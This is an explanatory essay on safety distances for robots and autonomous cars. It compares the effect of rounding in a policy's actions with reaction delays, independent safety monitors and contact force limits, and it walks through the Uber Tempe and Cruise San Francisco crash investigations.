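v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, T_r the reaction time and T_s the time the robot needs to stop. If no sensor measures the person's speed, v_h is set to 1.6 m/s. The example below uses a small arm that moves at 0.5 m/s and stops in 0.4 seconds, as in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022). Its reaction time is 0.1 seconds, as in *Safe physical HRI* (2019). The stopping distance assumes even braking. The last three values are only illustrative.

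| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h·(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 800 mm |
| v_r·T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 50 mm |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 100 mm |
| C | How far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them | 100 mm |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 50 mm |
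| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 1 mm |
| S_p | Total | 1,101 mm |

The person's own movement makes up almost three quarters of the total, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than the distance it covers.

Published distances depend heavily on what they include and assume. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 m for a larger arm moving at 5 m/s, but leaves out C and Z_d because they depend on the sensor. It also assumes that the arm stops within 50 mm in 0.1 seconds. An arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s over that time travels 250 mm, which would raise the total to 0.44 m.

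### Where the rule stands now

The consultancy IBF Solutions and the trade publication The Robot Report both report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installed industrial robot systems, contains the material from ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring. However, ISO's own page for the new edition still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complementary standard (ISO, 2025).

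ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself, does not apply to consumer products or to service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025). It therefore doesn't cover a humanoid in a private home, even though people walk just as fast there and the robot takes just as long to stop.

### A rounded action and a half-second delay

If the policy chooses each coordinate of the hand's target from 256 bins over 100 mm, rounding shifts the target by at most 0.34 mm. Counting the whole shift as an error in the robot's position increases S_p from 1,101 mm to 1,101.3 mm. Even this overstates the effect, because the joint sensors measure the arm's actual position, so a system that uses their readings doesn't need to allow for the rounding.

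Rounding can also change the arm's speed. Two successive targets can each be off by half a bin in opposite directions, which can lengthen one movement by as much as 0.39 mm. At 20 commands a second, this raises the speed by up to about 8 mm/s. The arm then travels roughly 2 mm further during the reaction time and braking.

Suppose the robot reacts half a second later, for example because it executes 25 commands at 50 per second before it reads its sensors again. If nothing else can stop it, T_r rises from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. In the extra half second, the person walks another 800 mm and the robot moves another 250 mm, so S_p rises to 2.15 m. The delay adds about 3,000 times as much distance as the 0.34 mm shift in the target.

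*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the condition to find the highest speed at which a robot may approach a person. If the example arm brakes at 1.25 m/s² and the person is 2 m away, the limit is 0.96 m/s for the short reaction time and 0.43 m/s for the long one. At 1.10 m, the arm may approach at 0.5 m/s with the short reaction time but must not approach at all with the long one.

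### With an independent monitor

The result changes if a separate system stops the robot. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the usual industrial arrangement, in which a light curtain surrounds the workspace and the robot stops as soon as someone crosses it. This stop doesn't depend on the policy. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, S_p would stay at 1.10 m whether the policy takes 50 milliseconds or half a second.

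This holds only if the policy can't override the stop command and the monitor is safety-rated, meaning reliable enough. For machinery, the standard ISO 13849 defines performance levels for safety functions, and the monitor has to reach the level the application requires. A second neural network that watches the camera image isn't safety-rated just because it is separate from the first.

The monitor's delay still adds to the distance the robot needs, however fast the policy is. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) treats the time needed to detect a worker as a separate term, which includes collecting the data and processing them on a nearby or remote server. If detection takes half a second longer, the robot again needs the extra 1.05 m.

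With a good monitor, a slow policy mainly reduces the time the robot spends working. A policy that detects the person early can move the arm aside and keep working, whereas a slow one continues until the monitor stops it. Better monitoring can also let robots work closer to people. *A General Safety Framework* describes systems that calculate everywhere the person and the robot could move, and let the robot keep working with someone about 0.2 m away.

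### When contact is allowed

Some robots may touch people as long as they don't hurt them. This method, power and force limiting, restricts the energy of an impact. If a part of the body can bear a force F_max and behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the highest permitted speed is

v_max = F_max / √(μ·k), with μ = 1 / (1/m_r + 1/m_h),

where m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and of that part of the body. With F_max = 150 N, k = 25 N/mm and masses of 4 and 40 kg, the limit is 0.50 m/s. An extra 8 mm/s from rounding would raise the energy of the impact by about 3%.

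Reaction time matters once the arm has made contact, although it doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the arm has trapped a hand against a table, and its servo pushes with one newton per millimetre of position error. If the target position keeps moving at 0.5 m/s for another half second, it ends up 250 mm beyond the hand and the force rises to 250 N, well above the limit. Rounding can add only 0.2 N. A force limit in the servo would stop the increase without waiting for the policy to react.

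### The other things that go wrong

The separation formula can express some other faults in the same unit. For the example arm, the extra distance would be:

| Fault | Extra distance |
|---|---|
| Rounded hand position, 256 bins over 100 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Rounded shoulder angle, 256 bins over 3 radians | 5 mm |
| The camera misplaces the person by 300 mm | 300 mm |
| Worn brakes double the stopping time | 740 mm |
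| The robot reacts half a second later | 1,050 mm |
| The sensors don't detect the person | No distance is enough |

The sizes of these faults are assumptions, and the table doesn't show how often they occur. A camera that misplaces people once a year may cause less harm than a delay that affects every movement. But rounding could cause the most harm only if it were much coarser than in these examples or if the system amplified it.

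An unfamiliar situation can cause any of the faults in the lower half of the table except the worn brakes. For example, a person in an unusual posture may be hard to detect, and an unfamiliar object may lead the policy to choose a path it would otherwise avoid.

The distance formula does not account for wrong goals. A robot that brings someone a cup of bleach instead of water may keep every required distance on the way. Finer bins or faster commands would not prevent this, and a monitor that checks only distance would not intervene.

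### What a robot trial can detect

Trials with real robots include all these faults at once, so it is hard to judge any one of them from the number of successes. For example, the real arm succeeded almost three times as often after Chen and colleagues retrained its tokenisers, which is strong evidence that the tokens had caused many of the earlier failures. But this improvement doesn't show how many of those failures came from rounding and how many from wrong tokens, or why 134 of the 300 attempts still failed.

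Sorting failures by what an observer sees doesn't separate these causes either. If the gripper closes 3 mm to the side of a handle, the observer may record an imprecise grasp. A badly calibrated camera, slack in the gears, a wrong token and coarse rounding can all produce that miss.

A developer could isolate the effect of rounding by logging the target before and after rounding, and the position the arm reached. If the arm missed by 3 mm and rounding moved the final target by 0.3 mm, that rounding directly accounts for only a tenth of the miss. Earlier rounding may still have led the policy to a different choice, so the developer should also run the same policy with finer bins, or replay recorded motions with and without rounding.

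Such comparisons need many attempts. Suppose finer resolution raises the success rate from 75% to 80%. A developer would need about 1,100 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 attempts each, the test would usually detect only a difference of at least about ten percentage points. Rare collisions are even harder to detect. If rounding caused a collision in one of every 1,000 runs, a series of 300 runs would contain no such collision about 74% of the time.

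### Tempe, 2018

Accident investigations can reconstruct a single failure in far more detail. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 m away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her:

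| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
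| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was moving across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The resulting error was large, because at a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s a person covers almost 6 m in 4.2 seconds, more than the 4.1 m width of a lane.

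When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might have caused violent manoeuvres, and it expected the human operator to intervene. The operator had been watching a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

At the start of that second, the car's recorded speed was 43.2 mph, and it was roughly 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have taken a constant deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which was above the software's limit of 7 m/s² but below the 9 m/s² that the police determined the car could reach on that road. One second later, about 3.6 m remained, and stopping would have taken more than 40 m/s². The software had no provision for braking hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the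 car hit her at 39 mph.

Besides the delay, the software let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Under that limit, braking from the start of the emergency would have slowed the car by only about 6 mph in the first second. The car had to start braking earlier, which depended on predicting her path correctly.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. As with the robot arm, an independent system could have acted without waiting for the main controller.

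The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. An attentive operator would probably have had two to four seconds to respond.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her, stopped, then pulled away with her trapped underneath. Cruise commissioned a law firm to examine its dealings with regulators and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to examine the crash. It published both sets of findings (Cruise, 2024), with parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out.

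Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. It sent the command 0.25 seconds before contact. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the published timelines and notes that the software first predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before contact. Of the 0.53-second delay, 0.37 seconds came before the prediction and 0.16 seconds came between the prediction and the command. The car was travelling at just over 8 m/s, so it covered about 4.4 m during the delay.

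Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either. Koopman puts more weight on what the car could have done. The car had tracked the pedestrian before the Nissan hit her, but it did not account for a possible collision between them, and it then lost track of her. Koopman also points out that the industry often presents fast reactions as a safety advantage of automated driving, yet this car did not brake particularly quickly.

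The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, started moving again about 0.05 seconds later, and dragged the pedestrian about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent identified the root cause as the software wrongly classifying the impact as a side collision. The car was supposed to pull over after a side collision, but in this case it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

The car's behaviour after the impact resulted from an error in the software's estimate of the pedestrian's position. The software also kept losing its classification of her as a pedestrian, but Exponent rejected this as the cause, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian. Koopman adds that the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them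 but did not track them.

More frequent decisions would not have prevented the dragging. The car took only 0.05 seconds to begin the wrong manoeuvre, and a faster controller could have begun it sooner. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without permission from a remote operator.

### Wrong categories and rounded numbers

Both cars discretised what they sensed in the broad sense that their software turned continuous measurements into labels such as "bicycle" or "side collision", but the errors didn't come from the spacing between neighbouring values. In Tempe, the software threw away positions it had recorded for the woman, and storing them with more decimal places would not have preserved them.

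Uber's later changes support this distinction. Its software still sorts objects into classes, but it now keeps an object's earlier positions when the class changes. Uber also removed the one-second suppression and made the software account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

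The one-second suppression in Tempe wasn't a form of discretisation either. Uber's engineers chose it as a rule, and it would have lasted one second however often the computer updated its commands. It still shows that a late response can be dangerous, whatever causes the delay.

A small numerical error can matter when it moves a decision from one category to another. In Tempe, the car's braking depended on whether a deceleration of 7 m/s² would be enough. If the required value had been 7.0001, rounding could have decided between hard braking and a gradual slowdown. The actual value was about 20% above the limit, so ordinary rounding can't explain the decision. In San Francisco, a similarly small error might change whether a collision is classified as front or side when the person is near the car's corner, but the investigators found a much larger problem in the tracking.

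Both cars used modular systems, with separate programs for tasks such as detecting objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion. An end-to-end policy turns sensor data directly into driving commands and may have no explicit labels. Without labels, it can't discard an object's track because a label changed, but it can still fail to use sensor data from a second earlier. That fault would be harder for investigators to find, because no log would contain an entry such as "side collision".

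### Looking for rounding in accident data

NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety, closed its investigation of Cruise in January 2025 (NHTSA, 2025). It examined 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, and three caused injuries. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed still. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. In its closing summary, the regulator identifies the pull-over behaviour as the defect and does not mention numerical resolution.

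Uber's records also describe events rather than numerical causes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car. These counts don't show whether a test car had braked abruptly because of a rounded or late command.

The detailed reconstructions of the two crashes identify errors much larger than rounding error that explain what happened, which is good reason to reject rounding as the main cause. But they are weak evidence of how often rounding contributes to other accidents, because two crashes are a tiny sample, neither car used action tokens as far as the published accounts show, and a robot arm has different dynamics from a car.

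A lack of recorded faults is also weak evidence. Uber's system logged no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash, although it behaved dangerously. Coarse rounding would not normally trigger a fault either, because the computer would be doing what its program specified.

Replaying an accident is a better test. Volvo and Uber both replayed the Tempe accident using different software. Investigators could do the same with one change at a time, such as higher numerical precision, finer action bins or a shorter interval between observations. They would need the original sensor data, the exact software and any random numbers it used. They would also need to run each replay many times with small random changes to the measurements, because if the vehicle came close to avoiding the collision, almost any change might prevent it in a single replay.
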